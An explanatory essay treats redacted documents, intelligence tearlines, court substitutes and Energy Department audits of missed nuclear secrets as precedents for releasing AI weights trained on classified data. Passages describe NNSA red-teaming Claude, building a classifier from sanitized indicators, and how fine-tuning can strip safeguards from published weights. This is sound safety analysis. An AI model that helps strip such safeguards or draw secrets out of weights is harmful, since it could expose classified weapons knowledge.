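# Redacted and sanitized government releases as precedents for releasing AI models trained on secrets

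## Secret documents, sanitized versions and trained model weights

A sanitized release is a version of a secret document or other secret product that officials have prepared for people not authorized to see the original. The simplest method is redaction, in which a reviewer hides or deletes passages and leaves the rest unchanged. Officials can also reword the text or write a new one. Governments have done this for decades, first on paper and then with digital files, and have sometimes published what they meant to withhold.

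Releasing a redacted or sanitized document depends on whether something made from secrets can be cleaned well enough to publish. The same question applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a government trains on secret files, since its owners may one day want to share it with allies or release it to everyone. Cleansing such a model means removing what it learned from the files so that it is fit for release. This problem is newer than that of cleaning documents, and the long record of doing so is the closest experience anyone has with it.

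### Classification and who can lift it

Classified information is information a government restricts by law because its release could harm national security. In the United States, most of it falls under a presidential order, currently Executive Order 13526. Nuclear secrets fall under a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which the Energy Department applies through a regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The regulation has three levels, based on the harm officials could reasonably expect from a leak: Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage", and, for nuclear information, Confidential for "undue risk to the common defense and security".

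Restricted Data (RD) is the legal category for information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a paper by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, explains that RD is "born secret", or classified from the moment of its creation, whoever creates it. Other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. In 1979 the government won a preliminary injunction on the "born secret" ground against the magazine *The Progressive*, over an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had based on interviews and public sources. The Energy Department's regulation, however, requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to decide in writing to classify information that a private person generated outside any government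 contract.

Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) is still classified, despite its name. It covers information that relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons, such as yields and storage sites. The Energy and Defense Departments have jointly removed it from the Restricted Data (RD) category after judging that the safeguards for ordinary national security information protect it well enough.

The regulation distinguishes information, such as a weapon's yield, from the matter that carries it, such as a report, slide or email that mentions the yield. Matter counts "regardless of physical form or characteristics". Declassification can therefore mean two things. Officials may decide that a fact no longer needs protection, which frees it wherever it appears, or they may decide that a piece of matter "no longer contains or reveals classified information". Sanitizing aims at the second decision,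 so that the document can be released without the secret, which stays classified. The word "reveals" makes the test stricter than a search for forbidden words. Officials may even classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value.

The director of the Energy Department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides whether to declassify RD information, and must decide jointly with the Defense Department for FRD. RD Derivative Classifiers apply official guides to documents in their own field. They may classify a document, but they may not declassify one unless the responsible department has delegated that authority to them. RD and FRD are also exempt from the automatic declassification dates that apply to other secrets. Anyone who wants to publish something that might contain RD must first submit it to the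 Energy Department's Director of Classification or an official with delegated authority.

Publishing also differs from downgrading, which moves information or a document to a lower level or a less sensitive category, for instance from Secret to Confidential or from RD to FRD. Downgrading enlarges the audience, but its members still hold clearances and face penalties if they pass the material on. Intelligence agencies do something similar with tearlines, parts of a report that give its substance at a lower classification without revealing sources and methods. A mistake in a downgraded document or tearline exposes a secret to people who have promised to keep secrets, while a mistake in a published document also exposes it to foreign intelligence services, which can keep a copy and study it indefinitely. Under the regulation, an unauthorized disclosure does not by itself declassify RD, and people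 with access must not confirm that what has appeared is genuine, so a nuclear secret can remain formally classified even when anyone can read it.

### What training leaves in the weights

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very long calculation. A program turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with other numbers, often billions of them, called weights, to produce a probability for every word that might come next. The weights are what the model learned in training, and they determine its behaviour. Two models with the same program and different weights can differ greatly in ability.

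Training sets a model's weights, which start out more or less random, through repeated small corrections. The training program takes a stretch of text, has the model predict each next word, and measures the error against the actual word. It then calculates which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the error and moves the weight slightly that way. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this over the whole collection of text, sometimes more than once.

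Training on a single document shifts a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the next document shifts the same weights again, so no weight or block of weights holds a particular document. Officials can mark a classified report paragraph by paragraph, which lets a later reviewer remove the secret portions, but a file of weights has no paragraphs to mark. Zhang and Henderson raise the possibility that only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" would count as secret. For that to help a releaser, someone would have to find those weights, and ordinary training does nothing to keep them separate from the rest.

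A model can reveal what it learned from a text in two ways. It may recite a passage word for word, which a tester can look for by comparing the model's output with the original files. It may also use the content without reciting it. For example, a model trained on ten years of a ferry company's repair logs might never reproduce a single log and still answer correctly that one type of pump tends to fail in cold weather, even though that sentence appears in none of them. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, notes that a model trained on classified data may likewise base its answers on that data "regardless of whether it recites the information directly". This second kind of disclosure is much harder to test for, because the tester has no fixed wording to search for and must think of the right question.

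None of this arises when a model processes a secret document that a user gives it, because the weights do not change and keep no trace of the document. *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community*, a summary of rules that US intelligence agencies adopted in 2024, makes the same distinction. Fine-tuning, which is additional training on an agency's own data, changes the weights, while connecting a model to a database does not. An agency could in principle return a commercial model's weights unchanged if it had only used the model on secret files, but not if it had trained the model on them.

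Publishing weights also gives away more than chatbot access does, because whoever holds them can query the model without limit, switch off any filter around it, and train it further. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warns that hostile users can remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning and then distribute the result freely. Training a model to refuse questions about a secret is therefore a weak substitute for removing the secret. Researchers have tried to remove secrets by unlearning, which means changing a trained model's weights so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge.

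### Training on classified data

For some years US agencies mainly used AI models on classified material without training them on it. For example, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on the Venado supercomputer (NNSA, 2025). Venado is at Los Alamos National Laboratory and had moved to a classified network earlier in 2025.

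In December 2025, Si Hammond, who directs NNSA's advanced computing programme, said that the agency would need a lasting ability to "train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". His remark appeared in *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, a Sandia Lab News article about a prototype called Chandler. Siva Rajamanickam, who led the project, explained that commercial models often do badly on questions about NNSA's work because their makers never had the laboratories' specialized data.

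The three weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, built the Chandler model together without pooling their files. They used federated learning, in which each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and machines. Software called NVFlare then averages the three updated sets of weights and sends the result back for the next round of training. Only weights travel between the sites. Executives at the laboratories had first signed a memorandum of understanding that covered data management and the transfer of weights.

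The public account gives more detail about the method than the data. The laboratories describe their datasets as unique and not easily shareable, but they do not state the subject or size of the data used for the prototype, or whether any of it was classified. Hammond's remark therefore shows what the agency intends and is no evidence that Chandler learned secrets. The design is still informative because the laboratories were willing to exchange weights where they would not exchange files. That is a reasonable choice among three institutions with similar duties of secrecy and a written agreement, but it is weak support for the idea that weights are safe in anyone's hands. According to Sandia Lab News, the team next aims to build a model that does not memorize or replicate the shared data "but still understand[s] it". Colleagues with clearances would want a model with that understanding, but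 the same understanding would make it dangerous to publish.

The infrastructure for such training has since grown. On 30 June NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, built with Amazon Web Services, for data classified up to Secret/Restricted Data. It is the first cloud with enterprise-wide authorization at that level, and it connects the agency's laboratories, plants and sites. It will host NNSA's first work under the Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science that President Trump launched in November 2025.

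In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing a US defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing a parallel plan, in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data in secure environments. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained inside an accredited data centre, the department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with clearance. Officials planned to start with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* named OpenAI and xAI, which also sell models to the public, as candidates. Both already had models in the department's Maven targeting and analysis system by September, when Vincent (2026)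 reported on the department's change of suppliers in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

The Pentagon plan does not involve releasing the trained copies. But Aalok Mehta, a former policy lead at Google and OpenAI, warned in *MIT Technology Review* that if everyone in the department used the same model, staff could get answers drawn from material above their clearance. This is a new form of the downgrading problem, and it has become more pressing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave defense, intelligence and energy officials 120 days to start exchanges of AI data and models that work across several separate secure networks. If a model moves between networks at different classification levels, someone has to decide how to classify its weights.

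### The missing rule on weights

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a part of the National Archives that sets government-wide classification standards, would normally guide agencies on such a decision. In Notice 2026-01, dated 30 March, ISOO (2026) told agencies that existing orders and regulations on classified information apply in full to AI systems. Staff may not enter classified information into a system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for that information. Before allowing classified information on any AI system, agencies should consult their information security and classification staff about what kind of system it is.

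In its notice on what people may put into AI systems, ISOO describes several types of system. An open system takes in new information and may adjust itself as a result. A closed system, such as a pre-trained model without updates, stays the same until its developers change it. An asymmetric system draws on outside sources but keeps what the user enters within a set boundary. The closest the notice comes to weights is a mention that open systems may update "internal parameters". ISOO attached no consequence for classification to such updates, and the notice sets no rule for classifying weights trained on secrets.

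None of the obvious later public rules covers how to classify model weights. ISOO's list of notices, current to 4 November 2026, has nothing further on AI; the later entries deal with matters such as declassification appeals, security equipment and lock combinations. In NSPM-11, which replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security, Trump called for a governance policy for AI in national security systems and for standard testing methods. The memorandum's public text does not mention the classification of weights, but it provides for a classified annex that could. In October, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools to help make classification decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The trial does not address how to classify an AI model itself.

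Two earlier policies come closer to the subject but don't settle it. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires staff to respect the markings on any data they use to train a model, but it exempts AI that is part of a national security system. Under the intelligence agencies' 2024 guidance, acquiring a model does not in itself count as collecting the data used to train it. Whether it does depends largely on whether the agency can access that data in its original form. This guidance was written for rules on what agencies may collect, and applying it to classification would be risky because a paraphrase of a secret is as classified as the original.

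Without a special rule, the general nuclear regulation provides a default. On an ordinary reading, a file of weights is matter because it is an electronic instance of data. If it contains or reveals RD, it is classified matter. If no guide covers a case, the question goes to the Director of Classification, who has 30 days to establish whether existing guidance applies. If it does not, the Director has 90 days from receipt to report an initial determination. Until then, the holder must protect the material as at least Secret RD.

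Before the weights could be published, an Energy Department reviewer would have to conclude that they neither contain nor reveal RD. A reviewer can check a report by reading it against a classification guide, but nobody can read billions of weights this way. The reviewer would have to question the model and judge its answers, and harmless answers may mean only that the reviewer asked the wrong questions. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the law might treat a model more leniently if its owner keeps the weights and filters the output, so that only the outputs could be secret. They argue by analogy and cite no court that has applied the Atomic Energy Act to a model. They also point out that a developer who releases the weights of a model containing RD "can't take it back", a practical problem that does not depend on any court ruling.

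## Writing a new version or cutting the old one

An official who wants to release something from a secret document can redact the original or write a new text that gives its substance. To make sure the release is safe, the official then has to check either that the reviewer found and fully removed every secret passage from the original, or that nothing included in the new text gives the secret away.

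Redaction keeps the original author's words and lets readers see where something is missing, so historians and courts tend to prefer it. Readers of a newly written version have to trust that its author summarized the original fairly.

### One report in three forms

An invented example makes the difference easier to see. Suppose an intelligence service holds this secret report:

> A clerk in the harbour master's office at Port Ellery told our officer on 4 May that the freighter *Corwen* will sail on 9 May with 40 crates of stolen rifles, listed on the manifest as farm machinery. The clerk saw the real cargo list in the harbour master's safe. We judge it likely that the rifles are for rebels in Maravia.

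A reviewer who wants to protect the clerk might redact it like this:

> █████ told our officer on █████ that the freighter *Corwen* will sail on 9 May with 40 crates of stolen rifles, listed on the manifest as farm machinery. █████ saw the real cargo list in █████. We judge it likely that the rifles are for rebels in Maravia.

A tearline might run:

> We have a report that a freighter due to leave Port Ellery in the second week of May will carry stolen rifles, declared as farm machinery. The rifles are likely to be for rebels in Maravia.

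The redacted version hides the clerk's job, but a smuggler can still learn from it that the source talks to an intelligence officer and has seen the real cargo list. If the smugglers know where that list was, they know whom to question. The reviewer could black out the verbs too, but each further cut leaves less for an honest reader to understand.

The tearline has no gaps where the report mentioned the clerk. It also avoids a technical danger, since a file made by covering words in the original may still contain those words. If the author types the tearline into an empty file, no software can recover the clerk's job or the date of the meeting from it, because the file never contained them. Editing a copy of the report down to two sentences loses that protection, because the copy may keep its earlier contents.

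The tearline can fail too. Suppose that only the harbour master, the clerk and one dock foreman know that the crates do not hold farm machinery. The words "declared as farm machinery" then narrow the search for the source to three people, although the text contains nothing about one. The author could drop the phrase, but customs inspectors need it to know which crates to open. Rewording does not help, because the fact itself points to the clerk.

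### How US agencies write tearlines

American intelligence officers work under Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, dated 6 September 2012. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. In a 2004 law, Congress told the president to have information shared "in its most shareable form" and gave tearlines as the example, as Aftergood (2012) notes in *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents*.

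Under the directive, agencies issue a tearline with looser handling rules than the original, but they lower its classification only "when possible", so a tearline can still be classified. Aftergood points out that the directive does not explicitly cover sharing with the public, although the method would suit that purpose.

The directive lists what authors may leave out:

- details that identify a source, and related operational information
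- counterintelligence and covert action information
- information from foreign governments that came with restrictions, or from sensitive foreign liaison sources
- sensitive compartmented information, which agencies keep under special access controls
- anything a court has barred from distribution
- anything else an agency head exempts with the Director of National Intelligence's agreement

The released version must agree with the original in its facts and judgments. Whoever wrote the Port Ellery tearline could not change "likely" to "certain" to make the customs service hurry.

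Some reports must have a tearline from the start, chiefly threat reports marked "originator controlled", which lets the agency that produced a report control its further distribution. The president's daily brief and a few other products are exempt. For anything else, a reader who wants a tearline applies to the originating agency and explains who will receive it and why. The agency generally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or the country. The requester may propose wording, but the originating agency must approve it. If the agency refuses, it must give reasons, and the requester can appeal to its head. If agency heads cannot settle a dispute, they can take it to the Director of National Intelligence.

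Leaving approval with the originator makes sense because only the originator knows the source. A customs officer who asks for the phrase about farm machinery cannot know that only three people know what it says. For terrorism reports that draw on several agencies' sources, the National Counterterrorism Center can bring those agencies together to agree on the wording and the recipients.

A useful tearline must also give readers some idea of how far to trust it, which makes the source harder to hide. When an agency passes on an unevaluated threat that names particular people, places or methods of attack in the United States, it must add an unclassified tearline and label the source's credibility. "Potentially credible" means the agency has a basis for believing the source, and "undetermined" means it has too little information to judge. The agency must add whatever context it can without exposing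 the source, and tell recipients if its assessment later changes.

Directive 209 refers authors to a companion, Directive 208, for methods of writing. The version then in force was *Write for Maximum Utility*, which ODNI replaced in 2017 with *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*. Under the newer directive, analysts should prepare for release before they write. If similar information of similar credibility exists at several classification levels, they should use the lowest. In the Port Ellery case, an analyst who found a shipping journal's report of suspicious cargo could cite that and leave out the clerk.

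The 2017 text also makes the consistency rule more exact. A sanitized version must match its original in "facts, judgments, confidence levels, and probabilistic language", which a checker can test by comparing the two. Neither directive sets out a comparable test of whether a reader could trace a tearline back to its source, and both leave that to the judgement of the people who know the source.

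### Substitutes in court

A criminal defendant is sometimes entitled to evidence that the government wants to keep secret, and one who receives a sanitized version may go to prison because of what it omits. The *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980) sets the procedure for such cases. When prosecutors hand over documents before trial, a judge may let them delete specified classified items, or replace a document with a summary or a statement admitting the facts it would tend to prove.

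The government faces similar choices later, once the judge has ruled that classified evidence is relevant and admissible. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)*, the government may then offer a redacted version or an admission in place of the evidence. The judge must accept a summary or admission that gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the secret itself would. In *United States v. Rosen* (2007), a federal court called fairness the touchstone for all such substitutes and added that courts may not question whether the information should be classified.

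So the executive branch decides what is secret, and a judge who can compare the original with the substitute decides whether the substitute is good enough. Suppose the captain of the *Corwen* is on trial for smuggling and claims that the harbour master deceived him. A summary that leaves out the safe would probably be rejected, because the captain's story is more believable if the harbour master locked away the real cargo list.

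If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still objects to disclosure, the defendant may not reveal the information, and the judge must normally dismiss the indictment. If dismissal would not serve justice, the judge can choose a milder remedy, such as dropping some of the charges, deciding the disputed point against the government or striking a witness's testimony. The procedure recognizes that an adequate sanitized version may not exist, and it puts the burden on the government when none does. Someone who requests a tearline has much less protection, because they can appeal a refusal but usually cannot compare the tearline with the original.

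### Ultra and the invented agents

During the Second World War, British and American commanders had to act on secret intelligence without revealing its source to the enemy. Ultra was their name for intelligence from breaking the enemy's high-grade codes and ciphers, including those of Germany's Enigma machine. If the Germans had suspected that their ciphers were broken, they could have changed them and ended the supply. A postwar study by the United States Communications Intelligence Board (USCIB), *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT* (communications intelligence), describes how the Allies disguised Ultra. The study stayed secret until 2014.

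In the early years the British circulated high-grade decrypts as reports from secret agents. Brigadier Tiltman, a British liaison officer, later described how three groups of officials responded. Those who knew the secret used the intelligence properly. Some who had not been told guessed the source correctly and sometimes misused the material, and the codebreakers had no control over them. The rest believed the cover story and threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels". The British had dropped this cover story by the end of 1943, apparently for political reasons.

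The rules in force by 1944 relied more on omission. Orders to units that were not cleared for Ultra could never give the precise time, date or place of an enemy operation, or the name of a ship, if the Allies knew it from Ultra. Commanders could not attack a specific target revealed by Ultra until they had sent aircraft or ground patrols to look for it, which gave the enemy an innocent explanation for the attack. Briefings gave pilots only details that ordinary reconnaissance could have supplied. A momentary tactical advantage did not justify any risk to the source. Summaries of Ultra material fell under the same rules as the originals.

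The US Navy still used false attribution in the Atlantic, where it told its ships that the positions of German submarines were estimates from radio direction finding. According to USCIB, the Germans concluded that the Allies had developed much better long-range detection equipment. The board judged that the late-war rules had protected the source and still allowed full use of the intelligence. It was assessing its own side's work, but the Germans' mistaken conclusion supports its view.

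The conditions were favourable, however, because the disguise had to last only as long as the war and the enemy usually had a believable alternative explanation. Peacetime publications may face patient readers for decades. A false source would also be hard to reconcile with today's directives, which require the facts in a sanitized version to match the original. The Allies also gave away clues that no editor could have removed. At the US Sixth Army Group in France, the American officer in charge of Ultra suspected that a French liaison officer, who could see generals going to a locked room every day, had guessed much of the secret.

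### The city named in the Oval Office

In May 2017 President Trump told Russia's foreign minister and ambassador about an Islamic State plot to attack aircraft with laptops. The information came from a partner country that had not agreed to share it with Russia. Miller and Jaffe reported in the *Washington Post* article *Trump revealed highly classified info to Russian envoys* that the president did not describe how the partner had obtained the information, but did name the city in Islamic State territory where the partner had detected the threat. Officials feared that Russia could use the city to identify the ally or the capability involved, and a former intelligence official thought this would not be hard.

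H. R. McMaster, the national security adviser, said that nobody in the meeting had discussed sources or methods. He later told reporters that everything Trump had said about a place of concern was already in open sources, and that Trump had not been briefed on the source (*McMaster Meets the Press*, Washington Examiner). White House press secretary Sean Spicer argued on 16 May that Trump therefore could not have revealed it.

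Spicer's argument does not hold. A speaker can pass on the decisive clue without knowing what it reveals, as long as the listener knows enough to use it. A foreign intelligence service that has its own information about who operates in a city needs only the city's name. McMaster's other defence is stronger, because repeating a place name that is already public reveals little.

How much harm followed is unclear. By mid-June *The New York Times* had reported, citing US officials, that Israeli hackers had penetrated a cell of bomb-makers in Syria, and *The Washington Times* (2017) repeated the account. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations blamed the officials who leaked the method, since Trump had not disclosed it. No public evidence shows that Russia worked out the source from the city. The episode is good evidence of what insiders feared but does little to show whether the inference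 would have succeeded.

### A list of warning signs for an AI company

The closest thing to a tearline in AI safety came from a similar need to share the substance of secret knowledge with people not cleared to see it. In April 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working with NNSA to find out whether its models could help someone develop nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming the models in a secure environment, deliberately trying to draw out dangerous answers. They could recognize a worrying conversation, but they could not simply share the classified knowledge behind that judgement.

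NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

Testing had to protect both NNSA's secrets and the conversations of Anthropic's users. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

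In the preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Every error was therefore a missed worrying prompt. Since the classifier missed 5.2% of the worrying prompts and mislabeled 3.8% of all prompts, about 73% of the prompts must have been worrying. In a set of 300, that would mean roughly 220 worrying prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones. Getting 80 harmless prompts right is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a false-alarm rate of almost 4%. Since nearly all real conversations are harmless, even a 1% rate would produce far more false alarms than there are dangerous conversations.

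Anthropic first ran the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The company caught the mistake with a second step that summarizes several flagged conversations together. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier misses.

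In an October WIRED article, *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Gault (2025) asked whether the project would work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". According to the AI Now Institute's summary of the article, she argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has none to protect.

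Anthropic's published results do not refute her argument, because they measure how well the classifier sorts conversations and leave out what the red team got from Claude. Still, her conclusion goes too far, because weapons-related knowledge can also come from public material, as the *Progressive* case showed. Her premise would be false for a model trained on classified files, which would have something to guard. But if the owner published that model's weights, anyone could run it without the classifier.

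Like every tearline, the list may leave out something its readers need. If NNSA omitted an indicator because naming it would have exposed a secret, the classifier may miss conversations that the indicator would have caught, and Anthropic would have no way to notice. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

For keeping secrets out of a trained system, though, this arrangement has a clear advantage over removing them afterwards. NNSA's classified knowledge could reach the classifier only through the list, the example prompts and the comments on test results, and NNSA's staff could review each of these before sending it. The comments need as much care as the list, because every corrected label gives the company a little more information about where NNSA draws the line. The same precaution would apply to training a language model from scratch on cleared text, which is the closest equivalent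 to writing a new document.

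## How often reviewers miss classified information

Cleared text is safe to publish, or to train a model on, only if the people who cleared it recognized every secret in it. The best figures on how often they fail come from the US Energy Department. Between 1999 and 2007, its staff re-examined records that other agencies had declassified, counted the nuclear secrets still in them and reported the totals to Congress. The department uses the term "inadvertent release" for each case in which reviewers missed material that was still classified and it became public.

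### The 1998 law

In 1995, President Clinton's Executive Order 12958 required most historical records to be declassified automatically once they were 25 years old. The order exempted Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD), the categories that cover nuclear secrets. But some of those secrets were in Army, Navy and State Department files, where reviewers had to find them among millions of harmless pages. The reviewers missed some, and in October 1998 Congress passed a law to prevent further releases.

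The current U.S. Code section, *Protection Against Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data*, bars an agency from declassifying a record under the automatic programme until it has checked the record page by page for RD and FRD. The agency therefore cannot clear a whole box based on its label or a few samples. If the agency finds either, the record stays classified until the Secretary of Energy and the head of the agency agree to release it.

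Congress lets agencies skip the page-by-page check only for records that are "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets, under criteria that the Secretary of Energy and the Archivist of the United States set out in a plan. This saves a great deal of reading, but mistakes are hard to notice because nobody looks at the pages.

Congress also required the Energy Department to report inadvertent releases. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the department at first had to report each one within 30 days. From October 2000 it had to report quarterly, and a 2008 change required reports every second year, starting in 2010.

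The Department of Energy (1999) sent 15 reviewers to the National Archives in January 1999 to find classified information that earlier reviews had missed, and had 44 there by November. They audited records that were already public and records awaiting release. Among those awaiting release, they stopped about 2,250 documents, some 22,500 pages, that other agencies had cleared by mistake.

### What the audits found

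The department sent Congress at least 25 reports and published sanitized versions, which leave out the numbers of the file series. After the first, the titles follow the pattern of the *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999). The table gives the figures from thirteen of them. The February 2007 figures come from *Various Resources*, a news digest by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that ran a project on government secrecy. The last column gives the number of classified pages per million pages examined.

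| Report | Pages examined | Total length of the documents at fault | Classified pages | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, August 1999 | 948,000 | about 14,890 | not given | not known |
| Second, December 1999 | 52 million | 560 | about 40 | 0.8 |
| Third, May 2001 | 100 million | 10,991 | 840 | 8.4 |
| Fourth, August 2001 | 28 million | 454 | 60 | 2.1 |
| Seventh, May 2002 | 2 million | 1,016 | 94 | 47 |
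| Twelfth, August 2003 | 1,281,000 | 4,886 | 574 | 448 |
| Thirteenth, November 2003 | 1,266,000 | 1,929 | 175 | 138 |
| Nineteenth, November 2005 | 150,960 | 2,537 | 115 | 762 |
| Twenty-first, May 2006 | 2,591,400 | 9 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Twenty-second, August 2006 | 465,760 | 6,405 | 736 | 1,580 |
| Twenty-third, November 2006 | 719,040 | not given | 38 | 53 |
| Twenty-fourth, February 2007 | over 690,000 | not given | 590 | about 855 |
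| Twenty-fifth, May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 9,191 | 1,193 | 296 |

The page count in the first row seems to be the full length of the documents, not the number of secret pages in them. The department wrote that it had found documents "consisting of approximately 14,890 pages". In most later reports it gave both counts, and classified pages made up between 4.5% and 13% of the documents' length, leaving aside the single-page microfilm records of May 2006. If the same held in the first audit, the 14,890 pages included roughly 700 to 2,000 classified ones. The rate in the first audit was then probably between 900 and 2,700 times higher than the rate of 40 in 52 million. Using all 14,890 pages, out of 948,000, would make it look 20,000 times higher.

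The most recent report in FAS's *Selected Energy Department Documents on Secrecy and Security Policy* is from May 2007, although its editor, Steven Aftergood, updated the list as late as December 2022. The law required quarterly reports until October 2008 and has required one every two years since 2010, so the department has either sent Congress later reports that FAS did not obtain or sent none. Either way, outsiders have no comparable figures for the period in which agencies moved to digital files.

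### Why the rates differ by a factor of 2,000

The highest rate in the table, from August 2006, is about 2,000 times the lowest, from December 1999. The difference comes mainly from which boxes the department opened and how closely it read them. Growing carelessness among reviewers at other agencies can't explain most of it, because they had finished with most of the records in both audits in the 1990s.

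The three largest audits, reported in December 1999, May 2001 and August 2001, together covered 180 million pages and found 940 classified pages. The nine later audits in the table covered 13 million pages and found about 3,500. The three largest audits therefore accounted for 93% of the pages examined but 21% of the classified pages found.

The change came after the Department of Energy announced a new method in May 2001. It would first survey the open files to identify the series most likely to contain nuclear secrets, close those series to the public, and analyse them in detail afterwards. The smaller, later audits were probably these detailed analyses. Secrets also cluster heavily in particular file series. In August 2003 a single Army series accounted for 338 of the 489 faulty documents that the Department found. An audit that includes such a series will produce a higher rate than one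 that doesn't, even if the reviewers behind both sets of files were equally careful.

Even if all 44 of the department's reviewers had worked on the 52-million-page audit for a full year of 250 eight-hour days, each would have had to review about 4,700 pages a day, or one every six seconds. The team actually started the year with 15 people. At six seconds a page, a reviewer can notice a stamp or a telling heading, but cannot read a paragraph about a missile base and work out that it gives away a storage site. The rate of 0.8 per million therefore covers the secrets that a quick look could find, and the true rate in those files must have been at least that high.

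The choice of material also explains the low figure of May 2006. That quarter the department examined microfilm and found nine single-page records containing classified information in 2.6 million pages. FAS's *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) called this the smallest error rate the department had ever reported, although the audits of December 1999 and August 2001 had produced lower ones. Three months later the department reported its highest rate. After the November report listed 38 pages, FAS's *Some 2006 Leftovers* suggested that the search had reached "the point of diminishing returns", but the next two reports added 590 and 1,193 pages.

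The rates could be too high. The department judged each document by the classification guidance in force at the time of the audit. If that guidance had become stricter, or if a passage was borderline, the table would count a defensible decision from 1996 as an error. The department does not report how many such cases there were.

### What reviewers overlooked

In nine reports between 2001 and 2007, the department listed RD and FRD separately. The reports list 973 pages of RD and 2,823 of FRD, so about three quarters of the pages reviewers missed concerned the military use of nuclear weapons, including stockpile numbers, yields and the accuracy of delivery systems. The most common kind of secret was the location of old weapon storage depots, as Aftergood (2006) noted when the department released its November 2005 report. The RD pages dealt mostly with the design of early weapons, with some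 on the production of nuclear material and on naval reactors.

This pattern makes sense, because a place name looks harmless. A State Department reviewer who reads a 1967 cable about a base in an allied country will take it for ordinary diplomacy unless they know that the weapons stored there are still a secret. None of the documents in the reports came from the Energy Department or its predecessors, and its staff made none of the mistaken releases. The errors came from people handling another department's secrets.

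The department thought that incorrect markings may have contributed to the releases. In the same nine reports, it counted 1,652 faulty documents, and 1,243 of them, about three quarters, were marked incorrectly. Some had the wrong level or category, others had a stamp scheduling them for automatic downgrading, and in some cases only the cover sheet was wrong.

The other 409 documents had correct markings, and reviewers let them through anyway. The Department of Energy's *Twenty-Second Report* (2006) reports the same for 92 of the 116 documents in August 2006. The 1999 audit had already found whole series of properly marked RD and FRD on open shelves. A simple search for the stamps would have caught the correctly marked documents but would have been unreliable for the rest. Anyone who filters a training set by classification markings can expect the same problem with documents that aren't correctly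 marked.

There is little evidence that anyone used the secrets. In its first report, the department found only one case with "compelling evidence" that a researcher had obtained and used classified information, which concerned the deployment of nuclear weapons in a foreign country in the early 1950s. The 25 documents it reported in December 1999 had been public for one to four years, but it found no direct evidence that anyone had used them. In May 2001, it reported that three documents had appeared on the internet.

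However, the department was poorly placed to detect the use that matters most, by foreign weapons programmes, because they don't cite their sources publicly as historians do. The lack of evidence is therefore reassuring about historians, but it is little help in judging whether anyone else used the documents.

The department argued that old designs are dangerous because they are simple, which makes them the easiest for a country building its first weapon to copy. That argument is serious for the RD pages, but it does not apply to an abandoned depot, and most of the missed pages were more like the depot information than the design information. FAS objected that the programme tolerated no release at all, "no matter how outdated or innocuous it may be", and that this used up resources that could have protected more important secrets.

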